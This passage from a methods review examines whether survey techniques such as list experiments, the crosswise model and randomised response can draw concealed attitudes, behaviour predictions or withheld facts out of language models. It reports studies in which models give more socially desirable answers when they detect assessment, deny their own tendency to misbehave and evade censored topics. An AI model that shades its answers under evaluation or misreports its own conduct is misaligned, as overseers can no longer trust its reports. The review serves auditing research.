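because the long list lets them choose a number one higher than the short list does. When r is 3%, a trait that 1% of people have will appear in about 4%. The same error barely matters for common traits. The survey's estimate for texting while driving was in line with the 27% and 31% that earlier surveys had found by asking directly.

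Many researchers analyse lists with a maximum-likelihood model, which can also estimate how the trait varies with age or education. This model treats everyone who claims all the items as having truthfully admitted the sensitive one. In Ahlquist's simulations, with a rare trait and 3% of people answering carelessly, it overestimated how common the trait was by about 15 points, more than twice the error of the simple difference in averages. Ahlquist measured this error against a true share of 12%, but the simulation's formula gives about 17%, so the model's error was nearer 10 points.

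The model also gave wrong estimates on the real survey. The simple difference put the rates of both alien abduction and voter impersonation near zero, while the model's estimates were well above zero, with narrow margins of error. Blair and Imai's test had detected no problem with either list.

The choice of harmless items also matters. A researcher quoted in *Someone wrote in* (2014), a post on a statistics blog, ran two lists with the same sensitive item but different harmless ones, and got very different results. In Egypt the two lists agreed, but lists can agree on average and still be wrong about individuals. Among women, the estimated share planning to migrate was about 2% from both the list and the slips. Yet Crépon and colleagues estimated that only 23% of the women who admitted such plans on the slips had also counted them on the list. They had to infer this statistically because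 the slips were anonymous. They suggest that some women may not have understood the list, and that plans to migrate were too rare for the list to measure well.

People find the crosswise model confusing too, because the answers "same" and "different" may mean little to them. *The Extended Crosswise Model Adjusted for Random Answering* (Sayed, Cruyff and colleagues, 2024) cites earlier studies in which 2% to 19% of respondents admitted answering at random. Random answers make a rare trait look more common than it is, and Höglinger and Diekmann warned in 2017 that false positives undermine the model.

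The extended version of the model splits the sample in two. If the harmless statement is true with probability p in one half, it is true with probability 1 − p in the other. People who always say "different" because it seems safer will make the halves disagree, so researchers can detect them. Random answers affect both halves equally and leave no trace. If θ is the share of people who always say "different" and γ the share who answer at random, the expected error is

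(θ + γ)(0.5 − π).

Sayed and colleagues re-examined four surveys about doping among elite athletes. To estimate γ, the surveys included a control question about whether the respondent was a licensed athlete. All of them had to be, but between 13% and 20% got the question wrong. Some may not have known that their sports association had arranged a licence, so Sayed and colleagues did not treat every wrong answer as a guess. They also gave less weight to people who had finished the survey very quickly.

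| Athletes surveyed | Doping estimate before correction | After all corrections | 95% interval after correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 354 | 16.6% | 5.5% | 0–17.7% |
| 325 | 37.4% | 28.0% | 14.7–41.3% |
| 915 | 25.1% | 16.1% | 7.1–24.8% |
| 813 | 16.1% | 10.7% | 2.7–18.2% |

The corrections lowered the doping estimates by a quarter to two thirds. The corrected figures are uncertain, and no drug tests or other records confirm them. But a researcher who took the uncorrected figures as evidence that people had answered more honestly would have counted a lot of guessing as doping.

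### Respondents who distance themselves from an item

Some people may change their count deliberately, even though they have nothing to hide. In *A Scent of Strategy* (2024), Rinken, Pasadas-del-Amo and Trujillo-Carmona asked 1,965 Spaniards how many groups on a list they felt antipathy towards. The list included drug dealers, compulsive gamblers, trade unionists and multimillionaires, and half the respondents also saw "immigrants".

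The list experiment estimated antipathy towards immigrants at 12.4%, compared with 15.9% for a direct question in the same web survey. The list estimate was lower because left-leaning respondents had a lower average count on the longer list than on the shorter one. This made their list estimate minus 11%, which is impossible, while 5% of them admitted antipathy when asked directly. Among everyone else, the list estimate was about 8 points above the direct one.

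Rinken and colleagues suggest that some left-leaning people lowered their count by more than one to make clear that they had nothing against immigrants. A count is a poor way to express that, because it doesn't show which items a person rejected. If a longer list had merely confused people, the effect should have appeared across the political spectrum. But the evidence is thin, because the negative figure is significant only at the 90% level and the list as a whole passed Blair and Imai's test.

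This would help explain why lists sometimes detect less prejudice than direct questions do. Rinken and colleagues also cite a 2021 meta-analysis by Ehler and colleagues, in which lists improved on direct questions by 8.5 points on average but did poorly on highly sensitive items.

### Support for the government in China

Direct surveys in China routinely find that over 90% of citizens support the government. Carter, Carter and Schick, in *Do Chinese Citizens Conceal Opposition to the CCP in Surveys?*, found the same when they asked directly about the Chinese Communist Party. When they used list experiments, estimated support fell to between 50% and 70%. They conclude that citizens hide their opposition for fear of repression. They call the list figures an upper bound on support, which would follow if some opponents still hid their views in the list experiments.

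Robinson and Tannenberg had earlier put four list experiments into a Chinese web survey, using common measures of support for governments (*Self-Censorship in Authoritarian States*, 2018). Hickel's *Support for government in China* compares several such studies. In the version published in 2019, Robinson and Tannenberg found 66% confidence in the national government. Other researchers found 62% trust in national leaders and 77% support for the central government. In an early study, Wenfang Tang found a gap of only 4 points between the list and the direct question.

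Researchers disagree about how much of the gap is due to fear. Another possible cause is carelessness, since random counts pull any list estimate towards 50%. But if true support were 90%, half of respondents would have to answer at random to bring the estimate down to 70%. If 19% did so, the highest rate that people admitted to in the crosswise studies, the estimate would fall only to about 82%. Carelessness could therefore explain part of a gap of 20 points or more, but is unlikely to explain all of it.

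A design effect could explain more. Respondents might lower their count when a list of ordinary statements includes one about the Party, whatever they think of the Party. An innocuous placebo item would help measure the effect of a longer list, but not the effect of including a political statement.

Other evidence casts doubt on whether fear changes people's answers. *In Search of Self-Censorship* (2020) roughly estimates how many people prefer to keep quiet from how much more often they skip questions about their government than other political questions. It also cites experiments in which Chinese respondents did not give more politically correct answers after researchers told them that the Party was involved in the survey.

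Neither kind of evidence rules out concealment. A frightened person may give the approved answer rather than skip the question, and this would not show up in skipping rates. Telling people that the Party is involved would also change little if they already assumed that the state could read their answers. But there is no official count to confirm the list estimates, as there was in Mississippi. The gap is good evidence that the way researchers ask affects how much support they find, but weaker evidence that a particular share of citizens is hiding opposition.

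### When a higher estimate is a truer one

Suppose 10% of people have an embarrassing trait and half of them deny it when asked directly, so a direct survey gives an estimate of 5%. A crosswise survey would give 10% if everyone answered honestly. It would also give about 10% if the same people still denied the trait and 11% of all respondents answered at random. In the second case, the estimate is correct by accident, and the survey has made nobody more honest.

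Researchers can tell these explanations apart by also studying traits for which honesty and guessing push the estimate in opposite directions. For an embarrassing trait that most people have, honesty raises the estimate and guessing pulls it down towards 50%. These effects are reversed for an admirable trait that few people have. According to Sayed and colleagues, Meisters and colleagues (2022) varied both how common and how desirable a trait was, and found that random answering had only a minor effect on the crosswise model's results. So guessing does not explain every high estimate, and researchers have to measure its effect in each survey.

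Statements with known answers, like the one about alien abduction, can measure it. They work less well for testing honesty, because respondents have little reason to lie about a harmless or absurd statement. Atsusaka and Stevenson proposed using a statement that is both sensitive and almost certainly false of everyone, such as having paid a bribe to reach the top of a waiting list for an organ transplant. Sayed and colleagues point out that it is difficult to find one that matches the sensitive statement under study.

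## Trials of survey designs on language models

Few researchers have tried survey designs on language models, and most of them measured attitudes, such as whether a model agrees that torture can be justified. Questions about attitudes have no correct answer, so nobody can check whether an indirect estimate is more accurate than a direct one. One large study instead asked models about their own behaviour, which researchers can measure separately. Survey designs could also target facts that a model withholds, which testers can look up.

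### Socially desirable answers

Salecha, Ireland and colleagues (2024) provided early evidence that direct questions distort models' answers in *Large Language Models Show Human-like Social Desirability Biases in Survey Responses*. They gave a 100-item personality questionnaire to models that newer ones have since replaced, and varied the number of questions in each prompt. When they raised it from one to twenty, GPT-4's scores moved towards the traits people admire, such as conscientiousness, by an average of 1.20 standard deviations of human scores.

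The models apparently responded to signs that someone was assessing them. After seeing five random questions, GPT-4, Claude 3 and Llama 3 identified them as part of a personality survey more than 90% of the time. Telling GPT-4 this shifted its answers about as much as asking five questions at once. A tendency to agree with statements explains only part of the effect, because a shift of 0.54 standard deviations remained when all the items were reverse-worded.

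If models slant their answers as people do, methods that reduce the problem in people might also work on models. Weeber, Hinz and colleagues (2026), in *Social Bias or Social Desirability?*, tested this with factorial surveys, in which respondents rate short descriptions of people whose details vary at random. Researchers infer prejudice from how the ratings change with each detail, without asking respondents what they think of a group. Weeber and colleagues gave four such surveys to eleven open-weight models, and each survey to about 500 people.

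In one survey, respondents played a landlord and rated on a five-point scale how likely they were to invite an applicant to a viewing. Human respondents rated trans women 0.21 points lower than otherwise identical men. None of the six post-trained models rated trans women significantly lower, and four rated them higher. Llama 3.1 70B rated trans women 0.18 points lower than men before post-training and 0.05 points higher after it.

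The same models still showed stereotypes on other tasks. When a multiple-choice question lacked the information needed to answer it, they tended to pick the stereotypical option. When they continued sentences from Wikipedia, they wrote more toxic text about African Americans than about European Americans. Weeber and colleagues suggest that words such as "trans" trigger favourable responses learned in post-training, so the descriptions don't reduce social desirability bias in models as they do in people.

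Weeber and colleagues' results only partly support this explanation. Mistral 7B favoured trans women by 0.17 points even before post-training. They also say that models were more biased on the multiple-choice test before post-training, but on the ambiguous questions, only the Qwen models' scores show this. Mistral 7B's bias score rose from 2.2 to 11.9 with post-training. Weeber and colleagues did not train any models or examine activations, which could have tested the explanation more directly.

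Rewording questions has had mixed results. In *Mitigating Social Desirability Bias in Random Silicon Sampling*, Chapala, Mironov and Deng (2025) had three models play 5,441 simulated Americans and compared their answers with those of real respondents to an election survey. All three models leaned towards the socially desirable options more than real respondents did. Asking what "this respondent" would think, instead of what "you" think, reliably reduced the gap for two of the models, Llama-3.1-8B and GPT-4.1-mini.

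Chapala and colleagues also tried a reassuring preamble, like those used in surveys of people, which promised that nobody would judge the answers. It had no clear benefit for any model, and it made GPT-4.1-mini's answers less like those of real people. Because the models were playing assigned characters, these results show how well they imitate a population, not whether they were holding back views or facts of their own.

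### Essays in place of ratings

Researchers can also infer a model's position from a task instead of asking for it. In *PRISM*, Azzopardi and Moshfeghi (2024) asked 21 models to write essays about the 62 statements in the Political Compass Test, a questionnaire that places people on an economic and a social scale. GPT-3.5 Turbo then rated how far each essay agreed with the statement. Its ratings matched those of human annotators on 88.6% of a sample.

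On average, the models refused 13% of direct requests to rate the statements and 1% of requests for essays. Claude 2.1 refused 83% of the direct requests and 1% of the essay requests. However, 52% of its essays were neutral, compared with 9% of its direct answers, so neutral essays may have replaced many of its refusals. Azzopardi and Moshfeghi report that 6% of essays and 9% of direct answers were neutral overall, but their figures for the individual models average about 10% for the essays.

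The positions inferred from the essays correlated with the direct answers at 0.83 on the economic scale and 0.56 on the social one. This suggests that the two methods measure something similar, but it doesn't show which is right when they disagree. PRISM also can't recognise when an answer repeats the official line. A censored model could write a fluent essay defending the official account, and PRISM would record that as the model's position.

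### List experiments on attitudes

Chupilkin (2026), in *Hidden Topics*, tried list experiments on Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-5. The prompt told each model that it was answering an academic survey and asked how many of the listed statements it agreed with. The short list had four statements:

- Two plus two equals five.
- The Earth revolves around the Sun.
- Dolphins are mammals.
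- The Earth is flat.

The long list added a sensitive statement that either torture, mass surveillance, discrimination or a first nuclear strike "can sometimes be justified". A placebo version instead added the statement that the Sun rises in the West. Chupilkin collected 100 answers to each list for every combination of model and added statement, shuffling the statements each time and using temperature 1 where the model allowed it.

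Adding the placebo did not detectably change any model's count. Adding the surveillance statement raised the count for all three models. The other three sensitive statements also raised Sonnet's and Gemini's counts, but barely changed GPT-5's.

Chupilkin then asked about each statement directly, 100 times as a yes/no question and 100 times on a scale from 0 to 100. Sonnet never answered yes to a sensitive statement. Gemini and GPT-5 answered yes only to surveillance, the only topic on which either model's average score was above 50. Chupilkin concludes that the lists revealed approval that Sonnet and Gemini conceal when asked directly, and that GPT-5 answers consistently whatever the format.

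The paper's summary describes hidden approval of mass surveillance in all three models, but two of them approved of it openly. The case for hidden attitudes therefore depends on Sonnet's answers to all four statements and Gemini's answers to the three that aren't about surveillance.

The list does not hide those answers either, because a model with basic scientific knowledge will agree with exactly two of the four harmless statements. A count of two or three on the long list therefore reveals whether it agreed with the sensitive one.

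Chupilkin mixed true and false statements to avoid floor and ceiling effects. The mixture keeps the expected count away from zero and four, but it also removes the variation that would conceal individual answers. The lack of variation makes the estimates precise. If every short-list count is two, 100 draws from the long list give a standard error of at most 5 percentage points. If the counts in both groups had a standard deviation of 1, the standard error would be about 14 points.

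The models answered differently when given lists than when asked directly. Post-training may have taught them to avoid saying "yes" to a statement about torture without affecting how they count statements. If so, the lists would be useful to an auditor even if the count conceals nothing. But the difference could also come from the wording or the surrounding statements.

"Can sometimes be justified" is a weak claim. Someone who opposes torture might accept it because of one far-fetched case in which torture would save a city. A model may treat the statement as a question about whether such a case exists when it appears next to statements about dolphins and the Sun, but as a request for approval when it appears alone. If so, both answers would be sincere even if they differed.

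The placebo can't rule this out. Adding a plainly false statement about astronomy did not raise the count, so the models were not just giving higher numbers for longer lists. But a model could reject that statement every time and still tend to agree with anything that "can sometimes be justified". A better placebo would have the same form and an equally obvious answer, such as "Poisoning a stranger for fun can sometimes be justified."

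Reversed statements would provide another check. If "Torture can sometimes be justified" and "Torture can never be justified" each raised the average count by 0.6, the estimated agreement rates would add up to 120%. No consistent respondent could agree with both statements, so this total would show that the lists were partly measuring a tendency to agree.

Chupilkin does not report a test for design effects or how often each count occurred. Researchers who survey people with lists sometimes report both, as in *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated* (2026), where about 1% of respondents affirmed everything on a list with the sensitive item. The distribution of counts would be especially informative for Chupilkin's models, because any count other than two on the short list, or two or three on the long list, would be a mistake.

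More draws would not settle these questions, because the 100 answers in each group all come from one model and one prompt template. The confidence intervals measure how much answers vary from draw to draw, not how they would change with different wording. Chupilkin accepts this limit and describes the results as tendencies under particular conditions, not as a model's true beliefs.

### An endorsement experiment

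Chupilkin (2026), in *Geopolitical alignment*, also ran an endorsement experiment on four models. Each model rated two proposals from 0 to 100, one for a shared digital customs platform and one for a shared system for reporting cyberattacks. Chupilkin told the models that one of four powers (the United States, the European Union, China or Russia) supported the proposal. He collected ten ratings for each combination of proposal and endorser, then repeated the experiment, asking for a short justification with each score.

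The table gives average ratings across the two proposals. Ratings with the European Union as endorser were close to those with the United States.

| Model | US, score only | China, score only | Russia, score only | US, with justification | China, with justification | Russia, with justification |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 80.5 | 66.6 | 63.2 | 82.2 | 70.2 | 65.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 72.0 | 54.5 | 56.9 | 72.0 | 53.9 | 49.4 |
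| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 85.0 | 49.9 | 36.2 | 85.0 | 69.2 | 52.2 |
| DeepSeek Chat | 85.2 | 84.8 | 81.0 | 74.8 | 61.5 | 47.8 |

DeepSeek, the only Chinese model in the experiment, rated the proposals almost equally whichever country supported them when it gave only a number. When it also had to give a reason, it rated them 13 points lower with China's support than with American support, and 27 points lower with Russia's. The same request made Gemini much less critical of China and Russia, so DeepSeek's lower ratings don't necessarily show an attitude it had concealed. Chupilkin suggests that asking for a justification can change the evaluation itself.

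The ratings may not measure attitudes towards the endorsers at all, because the endorser's name may have changed what the models inferred about the policy. The models' justifications suggest that it did, since they mentioned surveillance, access to data and strategic dependence when the endorser was China or Russia. Claude's ratings also fit this explanation, because they were lower for the cyberattack system than for the customs platform by 19 points when China was the endorser and 28 when Russia was, but hardly differed with Western endorsers. A respondent with no feelings about China or Russia might still think that sharing security data with them was risky.

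The prompt also told the models that they were only producing a rating for a survey simulation, not expressing a personal opinion. This may have reduced refusals but makes it less clear whose attitude the ratings represent.

### Predictions of a model's own behaviour

In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) measured how twelve model configurations behaved in nine evaluations and asked the models to predict the results. One evaluation measured how often a model abandons a correct exam answer when the user disagrees, with a separate rate for each subject, such as law or physics. The model then estimated its own rate for each subject. They scored the predictions by their correlation with the measured rates, where 1 means a perfect linear relationship and 0 means none.

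A list experiment was tried during development on six small and medium-sized models and four evaluations. The evaluations covered giving way to users, choosing a wrong answer because it earns more points, breaking an airline's rules as a customer service agent, and using forbidden tools under pressure. The lists contained behaviours that the model might engage in, and the difference in counts between lists with and without the tested behaviour gave the model's predicted rate of that behaviour.

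The predictions did not correlate with what the models did (correlation 0.00, 95% interval −0.09 to 0.10). The method also took about half of the model calls the study used for predictions, so Blandfort and Pawar did not extend it to the larger models or the other evaluations.

A final test compared the remaining methods on data that had been set aside. Direct questions about a model's own behaviour gave an average correlation of 0.04, and questions about what "capable AI agents in general" would do gave 0.16. Paired comparisons, where the model chose in which of two situations it was more likely to take the action, gave 0.22.

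The list's result comes from fewer models and different data, so it isn't directly comparable with the final test results. The table therefore also includes averages of the development results that Blandfort and Pawar published for the same four evaluations.

| Way of asking | Development, same four evaluations | Final test |
|---|---|---|
| List experiment | 0.00 | not run |
| Direct question about itself | about 0.07 | 0.04 |
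| Question about AI agents in general | about 0.16 | 0.16 |
| Paired comparison | about 0.15 | 0.22 |

Like the list, paired comparisons and questions about AI agents in general don't require the model to state an incriminating rate about itself. This matters most in PropensityBench, the evaluation that used forbidden tools. When asked directly, all the models gave the same flat denial for every situation, so their answers didn't show where they are more likely to misbehave.

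Blandfort and Pawar do not interpret the better results as self-knowledge. If a model had special access to its own tendencies, asking about itself should work better than asking about AI agents in general, but it worked worse. Showing the models the exact test questions raised the correlation to 0.24 when they were asked about themselves and to 0.28 when they were asked about AI agents in general. The average of other models' predictions about themselves correlated more strongly with a given model's behaviour (0.35) than its own predictions did.

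Blandfort and Pawar also compared each model's predictions with every model's behaviour. A model's predictions correlated at 0.27 with its own behaviour and at 0.25 with the other models' behaviour. They conclude that models have a general idea of how AI assistants behave, probably learned from text about such assistants, and describe it in the first person.

Models gave more flattering answers when asked about themselves, predicting rates of harmful behaviour 15 percentage points lower than for AI agents in general. Describing the misconduct explicitly could increase denial. One Gemini model predicted on average that it would choose the higher-scoring option 75% of the time, but its average prediction fell to zero when the prompt explained that the option was wrong and that choosing it was the behaviour being tested.

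The list may have produced a null result because the models did not know how they would behave, in which case the result is little evidence about models that withhold facts they do know. This explanation fits PropensityBench less well, because the models' answers about AI agents in general showed that they had some idea of which situations lead to misbehaviour, but they did not use it when asked about themselves. Blandfort and Pawar report that the list revealed nothing wherever direct questions had failed, so it apparently did not recover this knowledge either.

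The researchers also tried randomised response, which produced a correlation of 0.47 for one model on the evaluation about giving way to users. To get this figure, they had to learn from other data whether a higher answer from that model meant more of the behaviour or less. The model had not followed the procedure but had chosen the answer that gave it deniability more often in some subjects than in others, and those choices carried the information. Warner's estimator needs a known probability of each statement, so it could not have estimated a rate from these answers. No other model showed the effect.

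Other ways of reducing the need for denial were just as unreliable. Promises of anonymity and third-person wording did not change the denials. Asking in slang and adding that models do this all the time gave a correlation of 0.47 for Llama 4 Maverick on PropensityBench, but flat denials or noise for the other models tested. An auditor would therefore have no reason to expect a wording that worked on one model to work on another.

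### Facts that a model withholds

No published trial appears to have used a list experiment, randomised response, the crosswise model or an endorsement experiment to recover facts that a model was evading. The trials on attitudes and behaviour are weak substitutes. Whether a model agrees that surveillance can be justified depends on how it interprets "justified", and a model may never have learned how often it gives in to users. By contrast, a statement about a documented event is true or false, and researchers can often show separately that the model has the relevant knowledge.

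Models suitable for these trials already exist. Casademunt and colleagues have questions and reference facts for testing Qwen3-32B, and Cywiński and colleagues have released models that hide the user's gender, a secret word or an instruction. Researchers could use either to compare direct answers and indirect estimates with a known truth, as the official vote count made possible in Mississippi.

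## Whether the survey assumptions hold for a trained model

Survey researchers built indirect designs for people who know the answer, would rather not reveal it, and can toss a coin or add up a short list. A model trained to evade a topic may also know the answer, but it will not necessarily share their reluctance or be able to do these tasks.

### Motive

Indirect survey designs give respondents deniability. *Reconciling Privacy with Provenance for Language Model Watermarks* (2026) notes that in randomised response, someone who gives the incriminating answer can blame the chance device. Deniability helps only respondents who expect to suffer for telling the truth, and there is no obvious reason to think this describes a model asked about Xinjiang.

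Chupilkin argues that training gives models a similar incentive, because it rewards answers that developers approve of and penalises other answers. A model may therefore give approved answers while retaining different tendencies, and an indirect question should weaken the incentive to comply. Chupilkin adds that the analogy is limited because models don't have beliefs or intentions in the human sense.

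This argument works best for a model that considers who will read its answer and what they could infer from it. Training doesn't necessarily produce such a model. If a developer trains a model on many examples of deflecting questions about a protest, the model may learn to deflect when it encounters certain words. It could then react to those words anywhere, including in the fourth item of a list.

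One result from Blandfort and Pawar fits this explanation. The flat denials they found about forbidden tools also appeared when the question named a different model. If the denials were self-protective, questions about other models should have produced fewer.

A list might still work on a model that faces no consequences for answering. If developers taught the model to evade mainly through examples of written answers, the training may not have changed how it responds when the reply is a single digit. The list would then work because of its answer format, not because it offers deniability.

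Testers could tell these explanations apart by varying the format and the concealment independently. The table shows what each explanation predicts when the sensitive statement is true and the model knows it.

| What triggers the evasion | One statement, reply 1 or 0 | List, reply with a count | List, write out the true items |
|---|---|---|---|
| The topic's words | Evades | Evades | Evades |
| Having to answer in prose | Answers | Answers | Evades |
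| Being identifiable as the source | Evades | Answers | Evades |

If a single statement with a numerical reply works as well as the list, the tester can drop the list. If the topic's words trigger the evasion, even a harmless item such as "Xinjiang is in north-western China" may distort the count. In that case, describing the event without its usual names may help.

Testers should also report how often the model refuses the whole list. If it refuses 40% of the lists that contain the sensitive item and none of the others, an estimate from the remaining 60% covers only the cases where the sensitive item failed to trigger a refusal.

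### Concealment and counting

A person can count the true statements in a list silently, but many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and the obvious way to count is to go through the statements one at a time. A tester who can read this reasoning sees the answer to every item and doesn't need to subtract averages. If the developer hides the reasoning, the tester learns less, but the model still has to write that the sensitive statement is true, which is the kind of sentence it may have been trained to avoid.

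Turning reasoning off avoids this problem, but the reasoning setting doesn't reliably indicate how much a model reasons. *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (Huang, 2026) tested ten frontier models on moral dilemmas. At the low reasoning setting, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote no reasoning in 96.5% of calls, while GPT-5.6-Luna wrote none in 60.5%. Testers therefore need to record how much reasoning each call produced.

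Without reasoning, the model has to judge all the statements and add them up before it writes anything. Older open-weight models often make mistakes even in plain counting. Ait Hou, Mankarious and colleagues (2026), in *List Counting Failures Are Not One Phenomenon*, asked seven of them how many words were in lists of 3 to 15 words. On common English words, accuracy ranged from 30% for OLMo 2-32B to 86% for Qwen 2.5-72B. Several models tended to replace odd totals with a nearby even number. In one comparison, Qwen 2.5-32B correctly counted every ten-item list but only 5% of eleven-item lists.

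Newer models count much better. In *The Position Curse* (2026), Qwen3.5 models gave the correct length of sequences of up to 20 items 96% of the time at 4 billion parameters and 100% at 9 billion. But counting the true statements in a list is harder than counting all of them. *Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks* (2025) reports that models could reliably count how often one word appeared in a passage but did much worse with several words at once.

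Subtraction removes a counting error only if the error is the same on both lists. Suppose a model reports every odd total as the even number below it. If the short list has two true statements and the model also accepts the sensitive statement, it counts three but reports two, so the estimated agreement is zero. If the short list has one true statement instead, the reported count rises from zero to two, and the estimated agreement is 200%. Testers can detect such errors by adding a placebo item that is true.

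### Chance devices

Randomised response requires a coin or spinner with known odds, and models simulate one poorly. *Evaluating Stochastic Collapse and Implicit Bias in Multimodal Large Language Models* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) asked seven models to simulate a fair coin toss, 50 times in each of four languages. Claude Sonnet 4.6 almost always answered "tails" in English, Chinese and Spanish, but mostly "heads" in French. GPT 5.1's answers were close to even in Chinese and heavily skewed in French and Spanish.

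Models do no better when a tester specifies uneven odds. In *Large Language Models Are Bad Dice Players*, Zhao, Du and Wang (2026) asked eleven models for a draw with a 70% chance of one outcome, in 1,000 separate calls each. Eight models missed the target by 27 to 32 percentage points, roughly as if they had always given the likelier outcome. Only one model passed a statistical test. When the models produced all 1,000 draws in a single reply, the largest miss was 16 points, but those draws were not independent, because the model could see its earlier ones.

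The failure extends to more complicated random processes. *UnpredictaBench* (Abaskohi, Dabiriaghdam and colleagues, 2026) gave models 448 sampling problems and tested 100 answers to each against the correct distribution. No model passed more than 40% of the problems. GPT-5.4 passed about 15% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 under 5%.

Models can often describe a probability distribution correctly but fail to sample from it. In *Sample What You Say*, Arabi, Smith and Yadav (2026) studied a small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, which usually identified the distribution it was supposed to sample from. But for a coin specified to land on heads 0.5% of the time, it gave heads a probability of 68%. Further training reduced this to 4%, which is still eight times the correct figure.

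Post-training may be part of the reason models are bad at using a chance device. In *The Illusion of Stochasticity in LLMs*, Gu, De and colleagues (2026) asked Qwen3-8B to pick a digit from 0 to 9 with equal probability and to answer without reasoning. It put 66% of its probability on one digit, while the same model before post-training put between 5% and 14% on each. Evasion also usually comes from post-training, so the models an auditor most wants to question may be especially bad at using a chance device.

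Such biases make Warner's estimator unreliable. Suppose the spinner should land on the sensitive statement 70% of the time, but the model acts as if it always lands there. The share of "yes" answers then equals the true rate π, and the formula gives (π − 0.3) ÷ 0.4. A true rate of 30% produces an estimate of zero, and a true rate of 90% produces an estimate of 150%.

A tester could instead have a program toss the coin and put the result in the prompt. Gu and colleagues found that strong models can convert a random seed from the prompt into a draw from a requested distribution, so following a supplied coin toss should be easy for them. But a coin protects a human respondent because nobody else sees how it lands. The model's coin toss appears in the same transcript as its answer, so anyone who reads the transcript can work out what the model said about the sensitive statement. The transcript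 would also show the result if the model ran code to generate a random number.

The tester could delete the coin results and use only the overall share of "yes" answers. This would add the same noise as the spinner without protecting the model, because the coin result was in its prompt. If the tester keeps the results, they are in effect asking about a statement in some prompts and its opposite in others. Although Warner did not intend the method for this purpose, it can balance out a tendency to answer "yes" or "no".

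### What a hundred draws measure

When testers give the same list to one model 100 times, the answers are like those of one respondent answering 100 times. The estimate is the probability that this model counts the sensitive item, given one prompt and one sampling temperature, rather than a share of a population.

To learn how that probability changes with different harmless items or instructions, testers need to use many lists. Suppose they use L lists and draw n answers to each list with the sensitive item and n without it. If σ is the standard deviation of the counts for a given list, and τ is the standard deviation of the true effect from one list to another, the variance of the average effect is

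τ² ÷ L + 2σ² ÷ (Ln).

More draws shrink only the second term. The table shows the standard error when σ is 0.5 and τ is 0.2, both invented values.

| Lists | Draws per list in each group | Total calls | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 200 | 0.21 |
| 1 | 10,000 | 20,000 | 0.20 |
| 20 | 5 | 200 | 0.08 |
| 20 | 100 | 4,000 | 0.05 |

Spreading the same 200 calls over 20 lists cuts the standard error by more than half, while making a hundred times as many calls with one list barely changes it. A tester who treated every call as a separate respondent would report a standard error of 0.07 for the first row and 0.007 for the second.

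Testers can avoid this mistake by calculating one difference for each list and estimating the error from how much those differences vary, which is known as clustering the errors by list. Huang did the equivalent with moral dilemmas, counting each dilemma as one unit when calculating confidence intervals. Although the study used 1.35 million calls, no comparison had more than 18 units.

The lists should differ in their harmless items, in how many of those are true, and in where the sensitive item appears. The instructions and the wording of the sensitive item should vary too. If every list contains the same sensitive statement, the result still applies only to that statement, so an auditor who wants to generalise about a topic needs many statements and should cluster by statement as well.

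### Order, wording and the word "no"

Models' answers change with details that carry no meaning, such as the order of the options. When Gu and colleagues asked for a random choice from "left, right, up, down, fire", models favoured "up". When "up" and "down" came first, the models favoured "left" and "right", which had moved to the middle of the list.

Yes/no questions have their own biases. Braun (2025), in *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models*, tested five models on questions about legal texts, such as whether a contract clause was valid. In English, replacing a choice between two labels, such as "valid" and "void", with a yes/no question increased the number of negative answers by 31% to 203%. For four of the five models, "no" was also more common when the question was "Do you disagree?", where it meant agreement. German and Polish showed no consistent pattern, so a correction worked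 out in English may not apply to Chinese.

Huang separated several causes of such biases by asking both whether the model approved of an action and whether it opposed the same action, changing which answer came first, and replacing "yes" and "no" with neutral labels such as A and B. The scores run from −1 to 1, where 0 means no bias. With reasoning off, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored −0.91 on the ordinary comparison between the "approve" and "oppose" questions. Of this, −0.70 came from a bias towards the word "no" and −0.21 from a bias towards whichever option came last.

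GPT-5.6-Luna looked almost unbiased on the ordinary comparison, with a score of −0.08. With neutral labels, it showed a preference of 0.42 for the affirmative verdict, whatever word or letter expressed that verdict. The conventional check of reversing the question did not detect this preference.

These findings complicate comparisons between lists and direct questions. Claude Sonnet 4.5 rejected Chupilkin's sensitive statements in yes/no questions but seemed to accept them on lists. A strong bias towards the word "no" could explain this difference, even if Sonnet had no hidden agreement with the statements. The bias can't easily explain why Sonnet's average agreement also stayed below 50 on a scale from 0 to 100, where the replies are numbers. Still, a fair comparison would use numerical replies for both methods.

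Huang found that wording mattered most when a model was nearly undecided between the two options, and hardly at all when it had a firm position. Wording may therefore have fairly little effect on a model's answers about neutral facts it knows well. It could have more effect on answers about censored facts if training pulls the model away from an answer it would otherwise give, so the bias measured on neutral statements may underestimate the bias on censored ones.

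Reasoning can reduce these effects. It moved Sonnet 4.5's score on the ordinary comparison 0.70 closer to zero, but in Sonnet 4.6 it removed most of the bias towards an option's position and left the bias towards a word. Reasoning also makes the model go through the list item by item, so testers have to choose between making the counts less biased and better concealing the answers to individual items.

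Huang addressed this by letting models state a decision in free text and having another model classify it. Two families of classifiers agreed that 97.5% of the responses committed to a decision, and the results closely matched the models' numerical ratings. This method is less promising for censored facts, because free text gives a model the most room to deflect or repeat the official line.

### A design for withheld facts

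A list experiment on censored facts has to distinguish knowing that a statement is true from tending to agree with statements on the topic. Testers could do this by preparing many different lists of harmless items and adding one of four kinds of statement to each. The effects in this table are invented, and each is a difference in average counts.

| Added statement | Example | Effect on the count |
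|---|---|---|
| Sensitive, true | Chinese troops fired on civilians in Beijing in June 1989. | 0.55 |
| Sensitive, false | Chinese troops fired on civilians in Shanghai in June 1989. | 0.30 |
| Neutral, true | Martin Luther King gave his "I Have a Dream" speech in Washington in August 1963. | 0.95 |
| Neutral, false | Martin Luther King gave his "I Have a Dream" speech in Chicago in August 1963. | 0.05 |

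On its own, the effect of 0.55 suggests that the model accepts the sensitive fact more than half the time. But it also accepts the false statement 30% of the time. Its ability to tell true from false on the sensitive topic, or discrimination, is the difference:

0.55 − 0.30 = 0.25.

On neutral facts it is 0.95 − 0.05 = 0.90.

One simple way to interpret these numbers is to suppose that the language model uses what it knows in a fraction k of draws, and in the rest agrees with any statement with probability g. It then agrees with a true statement with probability k + (1 − k)g and with a false one with probability (1 − k)g, so the difference is k. On the sensitive topic, this gives k = 0.25 and g = 0.30 ÷ 0.75 = 0.40.

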